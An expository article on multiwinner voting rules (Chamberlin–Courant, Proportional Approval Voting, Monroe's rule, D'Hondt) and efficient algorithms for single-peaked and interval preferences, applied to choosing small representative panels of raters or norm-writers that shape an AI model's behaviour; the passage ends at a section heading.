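# Choosing a small representative panel to steer AI behaviour: proportional voting rules, opinions on a line, and polarised panels

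## Panels, ballots and opinions that lie on a line

Multiwinner voting is the branch of voting theory about choosing several winners at once, such as a parliament, a shortlist or a board, on behalf of a larger group. Some of its best-known rules date from the 1890s. Researchers have recently begun to apply them to artificial intelligence, where a chatbot's behaviour affects millions of people but only a few of them can help to shape it. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, observe that a small number of decision-makers still settle many consequential design choices. They count everyone the system affects as a stakeholder, including the general public.

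A developer who wants to share this power cannot ask everyone about everything. Some people have to write the norms, and some have to compare pairs of answers so that developers can train models on the comparisons, a method known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) point out in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* that today's rater pools are typically convenience samples that over-represent some groups. Coyne (2026) argues in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that representativeness matters most where raters have authority as stand-ins for the population, and much less where they only extend the designers' own judgment. Panel members need not be people, and in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) the jury that chooses among a model's answers consists of reward models, programs that predict what particular people would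 prefer.

Choosing a panel differs from choosing a policy because a panel has several members. Bachmann and colleagues treat the choice of one model architecture out of several as single-winner voting. Choosing the handful of values that go into a model's constitution (the written principles a developer trains it to follow) is multiwinner voting, with the values as candidates. Faliszewski, Skowron and colleagues (2017), in *Multiwinner Voting*, explain the difference with fire stations. A city that can afford only one should build it in the centre, where the average drive is shortest, but a city that can afford several should not build them all there.

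The right way to choose a set of candidates depends on what the set is for. If the voters are judges drawing up a shortlist, two near-identical candidates should both get in or both stay out. If the aim is diversity, so that every voter finds someone suitable on the panel, one of the two is enough. If the aim is proportional representation, each seat should stand for an equal share of the voters.

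### Voters, candidates and ballots

A *voter* is anyone whose views the panel must represent. A *candidate* is anything that could take a seat, such as a person, a written norm or a reward model. There are n voters and m candidates, and the *panel* (a "committee" in the voting literature) is the set of k candidates that get the seats. All the ballots together make up a *profile*.

Ballots come in two kinds. On a ranking ballot, the voter orders all the candidates, so cbdae means the voter likes c best and e least. On an approval ballot, the voter marks the acceptable candidates, which form the voter's *approval set*. A voter with the ranking cbdae might approve {b,c}, {b,c,d}, or c alone, because each voter decides how far down the ranking to approve. Approval ballots take less effort to fill in but carry less information. For example, two voters who both approve {b,c} may disagree about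 which is better.

### Rankings on a line

Suppose five candidates differ in how readily they think a model should refuse a request. Candidate a thinks it should rarely refuse, e thinks it should refuse readily, and b, c and d fall in between in that order. A voter whose favourite is c will presumably like b better than a, and d better than e. Such preferences are *single-peaked*, which means the candidates can be put in one order so that, on each side of any voter's favourite, the voter likes candidates less the further away they are. The economist Duncan Black introduced the idea in 1948.

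The definition does not restrict how a voter compares candidates on opposite sides of the favourite, so cbdae and cdeba both fit. *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (Elkind, Lackner and Peters, 2022) gives an equivalent test that is easier to apply: a voter's top two, top three and so on must each form an unbroken stretch of the line. For a fixed line of m candidates, 2^(m−1) rankings pass. With five candidates, that is 16 of the 120 possible rankings.

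Three voters with the rankings abc, cab and cba fail the test on every possible line, because each puts a different candidate last and only the two candidates at the ends of a line can come last.

The same three voters do satisfy another condition, which puts the voters on a line instead of the candidates. A profile is *single-crossing* if the voters can be ordered so that, for any two candidates, the preference between them switches at most once along the line. Here the first two voters prefer a to b and the third prefers b to a, and the other two pairs also switch once. Economists see this pattern in models of taxation, where if one voter prefers the higher of two tax rates, everybody with a lower income should prefer it too.

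The rankings abcd, abdc, bacd and badc form a profile that is single-peaked but not single-crossing. All four are single-peaked on the line c, b, a, d. In a single-crossing order, the two voters who prefer a to b would have to stand together at one end, and so would the two who prefer c to d. The first two voters in the order would then have to agree with each other on both pairs, but no two of these voters do. So neither condition implies the other.

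*One-dimensional Euclidean* preferences satisfy both. Voters and candidates are points on one line, and each voter prefers whichever candidate is nearer. *Core-Stable Committees under Restricted Domains* (Pierczyński and Skowron, 2021) gives an example with candidates a to e at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. Voters at 0.75, 1.75, 2.25 and 3.25 have the rankings bacde, cbdae, cdbea and decba. Distance from a voter grows in either direction, so the rankings are single-peaked. They are also single-crossing, because the preference between two candidates switches exactly at the midpoint between them.

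The converse is false, because distances add constraints that no ordering captures. Elkind and colleagues prove this with three voters and six candidates, and their argument applies to the rankings bcdeaf, decbaf and defcba. These rankings are single-crossing in the order given, and they are single-peaked only when the candidates are ordered from a to f or the reverse. Let each letter also stand for its candidate's position.

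- Voter 1 prefers e to a and b to c, and so stands to the right of the midpoint of a and e and to the left of the midpoint of b and c. Hence a + e < b + c.
- Voter 2 prefers d to c and a to f, so c + d < a + f.
- Voter 3 prefers f to b and d to e, so b + f < d + e.

Adding the three inequalities puts all six positions on both sides, and a sum cannot be smaller than itself.

### The median voter and the single seat

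Majority voting over three or more candidates can produce a cycle. With the rankings abc, bca and cab, two voters out of three prefer a to b, two prefer b to c, and two prefer c to a. Black showed that single-peaked preferences rule out such cycles and always leave at least one candidate who doesn't lose to any other.

For the proof, order the voters by their favourites and let x be the median voter's favourite. The median voter and everyone further right prefer x to any rival on its left, because x is either their favourite or lies between the rival and their favourite. These voters make up at least half of the total, so no rival on the left can beat x. The same argument covers rivals on the right. When the number of voters is odd, x beats every rival. When it is even, there are two median voters, and every candidate from one's favourite to the other's is unbeaten. Elkind and colleagues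 give the example of six voters whose favourites are a, a, b, d, d and e, where b, c and d are all unbeaten although c is nobody's first choice.

The median rule is also hard to cheat. With an odd number of voters, someone to the left of the median who pretends to be further left changes nothing. Pretending to be to the right of the median either changes nothing or moves the outcome further from their true position.

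So the result gives a well-behaved answer for k = 1, which would suit a question like how cautious a model should be on a numerical scale, but it gives no answer for k = 3. Suppose three voters rank the candidates abcde, three rank them cbdae and three rank them edcba. The median voter's favourite is c. This profile is single-crossing as well as single-peaked, so a stronger theorem applies: with an odd number of voters, the median voter's entire ranking agrees with the majority on every pair of candidates. The majority ranking is therefore cbdae, and the obvious way to fill three seats is to take its top three, {b,c,d}. But that panel leaves out a and e, each the favourite of a third of the voters, while {a,c,e} would include every voter's favourite.

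Which panel is better depends on how voters judge a panel. If they judge it by the member they like most, the six outer voters prefer {a,c,e} and the three in the middle are indifferent. If they add up points over all members, from 4 for their first choice down to 0 for their last, the six outer voters are indifferent because both panels give them 6 points, and the three in the middle prefer {b,c,d} by 9 points to 5. The median argument only compares individual candidates, so a rule for choosing panels also has to specify how voters value a set of candidates.

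### Approvals on a line

Approval ballots have their own versions of these conditions. Elkind and Lackner (2015), in *Structure in Dichotomous Preferences*, defined the two main ones.

A profile is *candidate-interval* if the candidates can be ordered so that every voter approves an unbroken stretch of them. The approval sets {a}, {b,c}, {c,d} and {e} are candidate-interval in alphabetical order. The sets {a,b}, {a,c} and {a,d} are not, because a would need three immediate neighbours. A profile is *voter-interval* if the voters can be ordered so that each candidate is approved by an unbroken stretch of them. The sets {a,b}, {a,c} and {a,d} are voter-interval, because all three voters approve a and each of the other candidates has a single supporter. The sets {a,b,c}, {a}, {b} and {c} are candidate-interval but not voter-interval, because the first voter would need three immediate neighbours.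 A computer can check for either kind of order in time proportional to n times m, so nobody has to know the line in advance.

*Multi-Winner Voting with Approval Preferences* (2020) relates candidate-interval profiles to single-peaked rankings and voter-interval profiles to single-crossing ones. *Proportionality from Sampled Approvals* (2026) also draws the first parallel, which Elkind and Lackner made precise. A profile is candidate-interval exactly when one can extend each approval set to a full ranking, with the approved candidates on top, and get a single-peaked profile. Equivalently, one can place voters and candidates on a line so that each voter approves exactly the candidates within some personal radius.

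The second parallel is looser. Every voter-interval profile extends to single-crossing rankings, but the converse fails. The sets {a,b}, {a,c} and {b,c} extend to abc, cab and cba, the three single-crossing rankings from before, but they are not voter-interval.

Requiring the same radius for every voter gives a class that is contained in both interval classes but is smaller than their overlap. For example, the approval sets {a,b,c}, {b,c,d}, {b} and {c} are both candidate-interval and voter-interval, but no common radius r produces them. If the candidates are in the order a, b, c, d, the first voter approves both a and c, so these are at most 2r apart. But the voter who approves only b is between a and c and more than r from each, so they must be more than 2r apart, which is a contradiction. Apart from reversals, the only other possible order swaps b and c, and the same argument rules it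 out using the voter who approves only c.

The widest of the interval classes is *voter-candidate interval*. A profile belongs to this class if one can assign each voter and each candidate an interval on the line so that a voter approves a candidate exactly when their intervals overlap. Dong, Bullinger and colleagues (2025) note in *Selecting Interlacing Committees* that this class includes both earlier ones, since a profile is candidate-interval when the candidates' intervals can all be points and voter-interval when the voters' can.

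It also includes profiles that fit neither a candidate order nor a voter order. Suppose candidates b, c and d are points at 1, 2 and 3, and candidate a is an interval from 1 to 3. Voters at 1, 2 and 3 approve {a,b}, {a,c} and {a,d}, which rules out a candidate order because a would have to be next to b, c and d. A fourth voter, whose interval also runs from 1 to 3, approves everyone. This rules out a voter order, because the fourth voter would have to be next to each of the other three.

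The sets {a,b}, {a,c} and {b,c} fall outside even this class. Pierczyński and Skowron showed that they are not *linearly consistent*. A profile is linearly consistent if voters and candidates can be placed in a single order such that, whenever voter v comes before voter w and candidate x comes before candidate y, if v approves y and w approves x, then v also approves x. Avramidis, Lassota and colleagues (2026) have since proved, in *Computing Thiele Rules on Interval Elections and their Generalizations*, that every voter-candidate interval profile is linearly consistent, but that some linearly consistent profiles are not voter-candidate interval. Whether people's opinions about AI fit any of these classes is an empirical question, discussed later.

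### The running example

From here on, we use one small profile. The candidates are a to e from above, ordered from "model should rarely refuse" to "model should refuse readily". Twelve voters fill k = 3 seats.

| Number of voters | Approval set |
|---|---|
| 1 | {a} |
| 5 | {b,c} |
| 5 | {c,d} |
| 1 | {e} |

Each approval set is an unbroken stretch of the candidate order, so the profile is candidate-interval. With the voters numbered 1 to 12 from the top of the table down, voter 1 approves a, voters 2 to 6 approve b, voters 2 to 11 approve c, voters 7 to 11 approve d, and voter 12 approves e. Each candidate's supporters form an unbroken stretch of the voter order, so the profile is also voter-interval. The profile can even be placed on a line with the same approval radius for every voter. If the candidates are at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 and the four groups of voters are at 0, 1.5, 2.5 and 4, each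 voter approves exactly the candidates within 0.5.

With one seat, the candidate with the most approvals would be c, whom ten of the twelve voters approve. With three seats, there are ten possible panels. The ten voters in the middle would each like a second member they approve of, while the voter at each end approves only one candidate.

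## Two ways to score a panel: Chamberlin–Courant and Proportional Approval Voting

A rule for choosing among these ten panels has to set how much a second approved member is worth to a voter who already has one. The Danish polymath Thorvald Thiele framed the problem this way in 1895. According to *Phragmén's and Thiele's election methods* (2016), he supposed that voters get some satisfaction from each approved candidate who wins a seat, and proposed choosing the panel with the highest total satisfaction. The first approved member adds 1 point to a voter's satisfaction, the second adds w₂, the third w₃, and so on. A *Thiele rule* is any rule of this kind whose weights never increase.

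Thiele thought the right weights depended on what the panel was for:

- In a governing body, each further member matters as much as the first, so the weights are 1, 1, 1 and so on. The k candidates with the most approvals win. This is *approval voting*.
- In a committee that has to investigate an issue from every side, Thiele saw no point in seating several people with the same opinion. The weights are 1, 0, 0 and so on, and a panel's score is the number of voters who approve at least one member. This is the approval version of *Chamberlin–Courant* (CC), which takes its name from two American scholars who developed a version for rankings in 1983.
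- For a body that represents a society, Thiele wanted something in between and chose the harmonic weights 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. A voter with three approved members contributes 1 + 1/2 + 1/3, or about 1.83 points. Forest Simmons reinvented this rule in 2001 under the name *Proportional Approval Voting* (PAV).

A critic named Tenow objected that Thiele's "satisfaction" was a fiction, chosen to produce the results Thiele wanted. The objection seems fair, since nobody measured voters and found that a second representative pleases them half as much as the first. The case for the harmonic weights therefore depends on the panels they produce.

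### The running example solved

With one seat, all Thiele rules agree, because only the first weight matters. They can disagree as soon as there is a second seat.

Take the panel {b,c,d}. Each of the ten voters in the middle approves two members, and the two voters at the ends approve none. Approval voting gives this panel 10 × 2 = 20 points, PAV gives it 10 × 1.5 = 15, and CC gives it 10. On the panel {a,c,e}, every voter approves exactly one member, so its score is 12 under all three rules. The full results are:

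| Panel | Approval voting | PAV | CC |
|---|---|---|---|
| {b,c,d} | **20** | **15** | 10 |
| {a,b,c}, {a,c,d}, {b,c,e} or {c,d,e} | 16 | 13.5 | 11 |
| {a,c,e} | 12 | 12 | **12** |
| {a,b,d} or {b,d,e} | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| {a,b,e} or {a,d,e} | 7 | 7 | 7 |

So approval voting and PAV choose {b,c,d}, and CC chooses {a,c,e}.

The panel {b,c,d} serves the middle well, but two of the twelve voters have nobody on it. One defence is that, with twelve voters and three seats, each seat corresponds to four voters (the *quota*, n/k), so each voter at the ends has a claim to only a quarter of a seat.

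Every voter approves at least one member of the panel {a,c,e}, but two of the three seats go to the choices of two voters. The ten voters in the middle, out of twelve in total, approve only one member, c, although their proportional share would be two and a half seats. If the panel decides by majority, a and e can together outvote c.

If a voter's second approved panel member counts for w, {b,c,d} scores 10 + 10w and {a,c,e} scores 12. The panels tie at w = 1/5, and a rule prefers {a,c,e} only if w is lower. PAV sets w at 1/2, so it prefers {b,c,d}, by 15 to 12. But PAV doesn't always favour the middle. If there were three voters at each end instead of one, {a,c,e} would score 16 under PAV and {b,c,d} would still score 15.

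Under both PAV and CC, a developer who adds a seat to the panel may have to dismiss an existing member. Suppose three voters approve {x,y}, three approve {x,z}, two approve only y and two approve only z. With one seat, x wins with six approvals. With two seats, {y,z} gives all ten voters a member they approve. It beats {x,y} by 10 points to 9.5 under PAV and by 10 to 8 under CC, so x loses the seat. Thiele noticed this problem too, and approval voting is the only Thiele rule that avoids it.

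### One good representative for each voter

Chamberlin and Courant (1983), in *Representative Deliberations and Representative Decisions*, worked with rankings instead of approvals. Their rule uses *Borda points*. With m candidates, a voter gives m − 1 points to their first choice, m − 2 to their second, and so on down to 0 for their last. Each voter adds to the panel's score only the points they gave to the panel member they rank highest.

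For example, three of the nine voters from the previous section rank the candidates abcde, three cbdae and three edcba. The panel {a,c,e} contains everyone's first choice and scores 9 × 4 = 36. The panel {b,c,d} contains only the second choice of the six voters who rank a or e first, so it scores 6 × 3 + 3 × 4 = 30. CC therefore chooses {a,c,e}.

The use of Borda points is a convention. Faliszewski and Talmon (2018) note in *Between Proportionality and Diversity* that any other scale would work, though Borda points are easy to interpret because they count the candidates a voter ranks below their representative. In *On the Computation of Fully Proportional Representation*, Betzler, Slinko and Uhlmann (2013) studied a version that scores a panel by its worst-represented voter instead of by the sum of all voters' points. In the running example, this version also chooses {a,c,e}, the only panel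 on which everyone has an approved member.

*Proportional representation*, a thesis on what fairness to voters requires, reconstructs the argument for counting only each voter's best panel member. Chamberlin and Courant took direct democracy as their ideal. In an assembly of all citizens, people can stay silent until the vote once somebody has put forward their view. A debate needs every view, but not in proportion to how many people hold it. So each voter has a claim to only one representative, who should be as close to them as possible.

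The number of voters behind each member matters once the panel moves from debate to voting, so Chamberlin and Courant wanted each member to cast one vote for each voter they represent. On the panel {a,c,e}, a would have one vote, c would have ten and e would have one. This answers the complaint that two members representing only two voters between them can outvote a member representing ten. But c then decides every vote alone, and a and e can only try to persuade c.

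The political scientist Burt Monroe proposed a different remedy in 1995. According to Betzler and colleagues, he insisted on one vote per member, and so required every member to represent the same number of voters, give or take one. Betzler and colleagues consider the objections to weighted votes substantial, because weights proportional to constituency size tend to give the largest constituencies too much power. The member c above is an extreme case, since c represents five-sixths of the voters but has all of the power. *Monroe's rule* assigns every voter to a member, subject to the equal-numbers requirement, and scores a panel by how well the members suit their assigned voters under the best such assignment.

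In the running example, each member has to represent four voters. On {b,c,d}, b can represent four of the voters who approve {b,c}, and d can represent four of those who approve {c,d}. That leaves c with the other four voters, two of whom approve c, so ten of the twelve voters approve their representative. On {a,c,e}, a and e each have to represent four voters, only one of whom approves them. All four of c's voters approve c, so the total is six. No other panel gets above nine, so Monroe's rule chooses {b,c,d}.

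Monroe's rule and CC both give each voter a single representative, yet they choose opposite panels here. CC chooses the outer seats because it lets one member represent ten voters while another represents one, not just because it counts only one member per voter.

### Separate blocs and the D'Hondt method

People can reasonably disagree about which panel in the running example is proportional. *Multi-Winner Voting with Approval Preferences* follows the common practice of testing a rule first on ballots that leave less room for disagreement. Suppose the voters fall into separate blocs, and each bloc approves only its own list of candidates, as in a parliamentary election where each voter picks one party.

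Say there are three blocs with 45, 10 and 45 per cent of the voters, and nine seats. In exact proportion, the blocs would get 4.05, 0.9 and 4.05 seats. Under PAV, a bloc's first seat adds 1 point for each of its voters, its second adds 1/2, and its third adds 1/3. With 100 voters, the points that each seat adds are:

| Bloc | 1st seat | 2nd seat | 3rd seat | 4th seat | 5th seat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
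| 45 voters | **45** | **22.5** | **15** | **11.25** | 9 |
| 10 voters | **10** | 5 | 3.33 | 2.5 | 2 |
| 45 voters | **45** | **22.5** | **15** | **11.25** | 9 |

The best panel uses the nine largest numbers, shown in bold, so the blocs get 4, 1 and 4 seats. The small bloc's only seat adds 10 points, while a fifth seat for either large bloc would add 9.

This is the same calculation as the *D'Hondt method*, which fills seats one at a time and gives each to the party that would have the most votes per seat after receiving it. The United States first used the method in 1791 to divide up seats in the House of Representatives, and more than 40 countries use it today. Brill, Laslier and Skowron (2016) proved in *Multiwinner Approval Rules as Apportionment Methods* that PAV and D'Hondt agree when voters form separate blocs. PAV extends D'Hondt to ballots that cross party lines. Thiele also proposed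 a version of PAV that fills seats one at a time and gives the same result as the full rule when voters form separate blocs. Sweden used this version from 1909 to 1922.

Approval voting gives the small bloc no seats. If one large bloc had 46 per cent of the voters and the other 44, it would give all nine seats to the bloc with 46. CC gives the top score to any panel with at least one member from each bloc. A split of 4, 1 and 4 therefore ties with 1, 7 and 1, which gives seven seats to a tenth of the voters.

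Monroe's rule also gives 4, 1 and 4. Brill and colleagues showed that with separate blocs it matches a different method, *largest remainders*, provided the number of seats divides the number of voters. This method first gives each bloc the whole number of seats it has earned, here 4, 0 and 4. The remaining seat goes to the bloc with the largest fraction of a seat left over, here the small bloc with 0.9.

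### Why the weights are 1, 1/2, 1/3

Suppose one bloc has 10 voters and another has 20. If seats are to be proportional to bloc size, the larger bloc's second seat should add as many points as the smaller bloc's first. The larger bloc's second seat adds 20 × w₂ points and the smaller bloc's first adds 10, so w₂ must be 1/2. The same argument for the third seat of a bloc of 30 gives w₃ = 1/3.

Brill and colleagues turned this idea into a proof. They required that a bloc with enough voters for ℓ whole seats always get at least ℓ, a condition called *lower quota*, and constructed elections in which any other weights break it. Two cases show how the proof works.

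- **The second weight is too high, say 0.6.** Take one bloc of 10 voters and ten blocs of 19, with 20 seats. There are 200 voters, so 10 voters make up a quota and the small bloc has earned a seat. But a second seat for a bloc of 19 adds 11.4 points, which is more than 10. The larger blocs take all 20 seats. Under PAV a second seat would add only 9.5, and the small bloc would get its seat.
- **The second weight is too low, say 0.4.** Take one bloc of 20 voters and ten blocs of 9, with 11 seats. A quota is again 10 voters, so the large bloc has earned two seats. Its second seat adds only 8 points, though, which is less than the 9 points from a first seat for any of the small blocs. The large bloc ends up with one seat, and all ten small blocs get one without having a full quota. Under PAV the large bloc's second seat would add 10 points, and it would get both seats.

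With larger blocs, even weights that are only slightly wrong fail in the same way. Similar elections determine the third and all later weights. CC, whose second weight is zero, fails in the second way.

*Consistent Approval-Based Multi-Winner Rules* (2017) extends the result to a wider class of rules, in which a voter's points may also depend on how many candidates they approve. PAV is still the only rule in this class that agrees with D'Hondt on separate blocs. *Single-Peakedness and Total Unimodularity* (Peters, 2016) notes that the harmonic weights are also the only ones that satisfy extended justified representation, a guarantee for groups of voters whose ballots only partly overlap.

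These results show that PAV is the right Thiele rule for one standard of proportionality, but there are others. The weights 1, 1/3, 1/5 and so on give the *Sainte-Laguë method*, which countries such as Norway and New Zealand use. Brill and colleagues compare the methods on blocs of 6, 7, 39 and 48 voters with ten seats. D'Hondt gives them 0, 0, 4 and 6 seats, largest remainders gives 0, 1, 4 and 5, and Sainte-Laguë gives 1, 1, 4 and 4. D'Hondt favours large blocs, as does PAV. The largest bloc would get 4.8 seats in exact proportion, but D'Hondt gives it 6 and gives none to the 13 voters in the two smallest blocs.

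### Covering every view or counting heads

Duncan Black, who introduced single-peaked preferences, wanted an assembly to be a microcosm of the country, in which each shade of opinion has the same share of the seats as it has of the population. Chamberlin and Courant wanted every voter to have a good representative. Both described their aim as proportional representation, but later researchers distinguish the two aims, and Faliszewski and colleagues class Monroe's rule as proportional and CC as not.

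Faliszewski and Talmon illustrate the conflict with an election for five seats, in which groups A to E make up 72, 11, 10, 6 and 1 per cent of the voters. CC gives each group one seat. That would be odd if the voters were citizens electing a parliament, since 1 per cent of them would have as many seats as 72 per cent. It makes more sense if they are airline passengers choosing films for a long flight, because a passenger can only watch one film at a time. Even then, Faliszewski and Talmon point out, the 72 per cent might complain that they have only one film to choose from.

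They also propose a compromise that limits the ratio between the numbers of voters any two members may represent. A limit of 1 gives Monroe's rule, and no limit gives CC. The table compares these rules with PAV, whose row follows from the D'Hondt calculation.

| Rule | Seats for A, B, C, D, E | Voters whose group has no seat |
|---|---|---|
| PAV | 5, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 28% |
| Monroe | 4, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 17% |
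| Compromise with a limit of 2 | 3, 1, 1, 0, 0 | 7% |
| CC | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0% |

PAV gives the fifth seat to A because 72/5 = 14.4, which is more than B's 11. A then has all five seats, although its exact proportional share is 3.6, so PAV can give every seat on a small panel to one group. With nine seats, PAV would give A seven, B one and C one, and only 7 per cent of the voters would be unrepresented. The choice of rule therefore matters most when the panel is small.

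The choice of rule for a panel that shapes an AI model should depend on what the members will do. CC is a good fit if they will list objections to a draft set of norms or find requests that the model handles badly, because a missing view means a missed objection and a second person with the same view adds little. If the members are raters whose comparisons all count equally in training, CC would give small groups far more influence over the model than their share of the population warrants. PAV or Monroe's rule is safer there. A developer could also adopt Chamberlin and Courant's full proposal and weight each rater's judgments by the number of people the rater represents. This is easy to do in software, but one rater's mistakes and quirks may then count for thousands of people.

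CC also depends more than PAV on a close match between voter and representative. According to the thesis, one person probably cannot represent all of a voter's interests. Someone who shares a voter's views on when a model should refuse a request may disagree with that voter about privacy or political bias. A voter from a large bloc may have only one approved member under CC but usually has several under PAV, who are less likely to all disagree with the voter on the same issue.

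## Finding the best panel quickly when opinions lie on a line

The running example has only ten possible panels, few enough to score by hand. But a developer choosing 20 of 1,000 volunteers has about 3.4 × 10^41 possible panels. A computer that scored a billion billion panels every second would need around 10^16 years to score them all.

For CC and PAV, nobody knows a method that avoids this kind of explosion on every profile. A method runs in *polynomial time* if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. Both rules are *NP-hard*, which means that a polynomial-time method that always found the best panel could also be used to solve thousands of other problems for which nobody has such a method. Most computer scientists believe that none exists.

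Finding the best panel is hard even when the ballots are very simple. If each voter approves exactly two candidates and each candidate has exactly three supporters, we can draw the candidates as points and the voters as links between them. A panel of k members collects 3k approvals, but PAV deducts half a point for each voter who approves two members, and CC deducts a whole point. The panel can therefore score 3k only if no link joins two of its members. Deciding whether a network contains k points with no links between them is a classic NP-hard problem, even when every point has three links. The same argument covers every Thiele rule whose second weight is lower than its first. Approval voting avoids this difficulty because it only requires counting each candidate's approvals.

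Finding the best panel can be slow even when the panel is small. Trying every panel of k members from m candidates takes roughly m^k steps, and Betzler and colleagues gave strong evidence that no method for CC or Monroe's rule can limit the rapid growth in running time to a factor that depends only on k.

NP-hardness concerns the worst case, though. Good software might find the best 20 of 1,000 volunteers in minutes or run for years, and the developer may not know in advance which. When opinions lie on a line, three methods remove that risk.

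### Building a CC panel from left to right

For CC, Betzler and colleagues use *dynamic programming*, which solves small versions of a problem first and builds larger ones from them. Number the candidates 1 to m along the line, and let u(v,i) be the points that voter v gives candidate i. Let S(i,j) be the highest CC score of any panel with j members whose rightmost member is i. Betzler and colleagues minimise dissatisfaction instead of maximising points, but the calculation is equivalent:

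- For one seat, S(i,1) is the sum of u(v,i) over all voters.
- For j seats, S(i,j) is the highest value of S(p,j−1) + G(p,i) over all candidates p to the left of i. Here G(p,i) adds up u(v,i) − u(v,p) over the voters who prefer i to p.
- The best score for k seats is the highest S(i,k).

When i joins a panel whose rightmost member is p, this recurrence compares i only with p. This is enough because preferences are single-peaked. If a voter prefers i to p, the voter's favourite must be to the right of p, so the voter likes p at least as much as anyone further left. Therefore p was the voter's representative before i joined. All other voters keep the representative they had.

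In the running example, G(p,i) is the number of voters who approve i but not p. The scores are:

| Rightmost member | 1 seat | 2 seats | 3 seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | – | – |
| b | 5 | 6 | – |
| c | 10 | 11 | 11 |
| d | 5 | 10 | 11 |
| e | 1 | 11 | 12 |

The score of 11 for c with two seats comes from adding c to a, which gives 1 + 10. Adding c to b would give only 5 + 5. The best score for three seats is 12, with e as the rightmost member. To recover the panel, we trace the steps back from e to c and then to a, which gives {a,c,e}, as before.

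The method would fail if some voter approved a and c but not b. When c joined the panel {a,b}, the recurrence would count that voter as newly represented, although a already represented them.

The slowest part is computing G for every pair of candidates. This takes O(nm²) time, meaning the number of steps grows at most in proportion to nm². If 1,000 volunteers vote on one another, there are about half a million pairs and 1,000 voters to check for each pair, so the whole computation takes seconds.

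Sornat, Vassilevska Williams and Xu (2022), in *Near-Tight Algorithms for the Chamberlin-Courant and Thiele Voting Rules*, reduced the running time to nearly the time it takes just to read the ballots. They treat a panel as a route along the line that starts before the first candidate, stops at each member and ends after the last candidate. Each leg's weight is the change in total dissatisfaction when the next member joins, so the best panel is the route with the lowest total weight among those with exactly k + 1 legs. Existing route-finding algorithms can skip most of the possible legs because the combined weight of a leg from i to j and a leg from i+1 to j+1 is never more than that of a leg from i to j+1 and a leg from i+1 to j. The total time is about nm log n, plus a term only slightly larger than m. For the 1,000 volunteers, that is on the order of ten million steps instead of half a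 billion.

The version of CC that depends only on the worst-represented voter is even easier to solve. Once we fix a minimum standard, each voter has an unbroken stretch of acceptable candidates. The algorithm finds the voter whose stretch ends first, seats the last candidate in it, removes every voter this candidate satisfies, and repeats. In the running example, this seats a, then c, then e.

Monroe's rule is harder because each member can represent only about n/k voters. A voter may be assigned a more distant member because the nearest one is full, and moving one voter can displace a chain of others. Betzler and colleagues proved that the rule stays NP-hard on single-peaked profiles if voters can give candidates any whole-number scores, including equal ones. They left the case of Borda points open. For approval ballots they found a polynomial-time method, but its time bound is proportional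 to n³m³k³. With 1,000 volunteers voting on one another for 20 seats, n³m³k³ is 8 × 10^21, so the method could still be slow despite running in polynomial time.

### An integer program for PAV

The left-to-right method relies on each voter having a single representative. Under PAV, the value of a new member depends on how many approved members each voter already has, so an algorithm must track much more. Elkind and Lackner's algorithm for candidate-interval profiles records which of the last s candidates have seats, where s is the size of the largest approval set. Its running time grows with 2^s, which is practical for s = 10 but impractical for s = 50. They conjectured that PAV is NP-hard on both candidate-interval and voter-interval profiles.

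Peters refuted the candidate-interval half of the conjecture by writing PAV as an *integer program*, a set of linear constraints on whole-number unknowns with a linear score to maximise. The unknown y(c) is 1 if candidate c gets a seat and 0 otherwise. The unknown x(v,ℓ) is 1 if voter v gets credit for an ℓ-th approved member. The program is:

- Maximise the sum over all voters of x(v,1) + x(v,2)/2 + … + x(v,k)/k.
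- The sum of y(c) over all candidates must equal k.
- For each voter v, x(v,1) + … + x(v,k) must be at most the sum of y(c) over the candidates v approves.
- Every unknown must be 0 or 1.

No constraint makes a voter collect the full point before the half point, but none is needed, because taking the half point first would never give a higher score.

Integer programs are NP-hard in general, but *linear programs*, whose unknowns can be fractions, are not. Letting every unknown take any value from 0 to 1 turns the integer program into a linear program, but the solution may then give a candidate half a seat. Suppose six voters approve {a,b}, {a,c}, {b,c}, {d,e}, {d,f} and {e,f} respectively, and there are three seats. If each of the six candidates gets half a seat, each voter has one approved seat in total, and the score is 6. The best panels of whole people, such as {a,b,d}, score 5.5.

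Whether fractions can appear depends on the table of coefficients in the constraints. A linear program always has a best solution at a corner of the region that the constraints allow. At a corner, enough constraints hold exactly to determine all the unknowns, so the corner is the solution to a set of linear equations. Its values are fractions whose denominator is the *determinant* of the equations' coefficients, a number computed from a square table. The ballots {a,b}, {a,c} and {b,c} give the rows 110, 101 and 011, whose determinant of −2 produces the half seats.

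A table is *totally unimodular* if every square block left after deleting rows and columns has determinant −1, 0 or 1. The denominators are then never larger than 1, so every corner has whole-number coordinates if the constants in the constraints are whole numbers.

On a candidate-interval profile, put the columns in the order of the line. In the running example, the part of the table that concerns the seats is:

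| | a | b | c | d | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter who approves {a} | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Voters who approve {b,c} | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Voters who approve {c,d} | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Voter who approves {e} | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Seat count | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The ones in each row are consecutive, and any table with this property is totally unimodular. To see why, take a square block and subtract from each column the column before it, which doesn't change the determinant. Each run of ones becomes a 1 where the run started and a −1 just after it ended, with no −1 if the run reached the last column. If some row now has only one non-zero entry, delete that row and the entry's column, which can change only the sign of the determinant. Repeat until no such row remains. If this removes the whole block, the determinant is 1 or −1. If it stops before then, either some row contains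 only zeros or every remaining row contains one 1 and one −1 and so adds up to zero. In both cases the determinant is 0.

The x unknowns don't change this, because each appears in only one voter's constraint and so adds a column with a single non-zero entry. The linear program therefore has a best solution in whole numbers, and a computer can find the best PAV panel in polynomial time. The same holds for any other Thiele rule, since the weights appear only in the score and not in the constraints.

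Peters wrote a similar program for CC with rankings. Each voter earns one point for every rank k at which the panel includes at least one of their top k candidates. On a single-peaked profile, a voter's top k candidates always form an unbroken stretch of the line, so the ones are consecutive again.

With this approach, nobody has to find the line first. Standard software for integer programs starts by solving a version that allows fractions, and stops if the answer is already in whole numbers. If the ballots don't fit a line, the software still finds the best panel, but it isn't guaranteed to be fast.

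### A price for each seat

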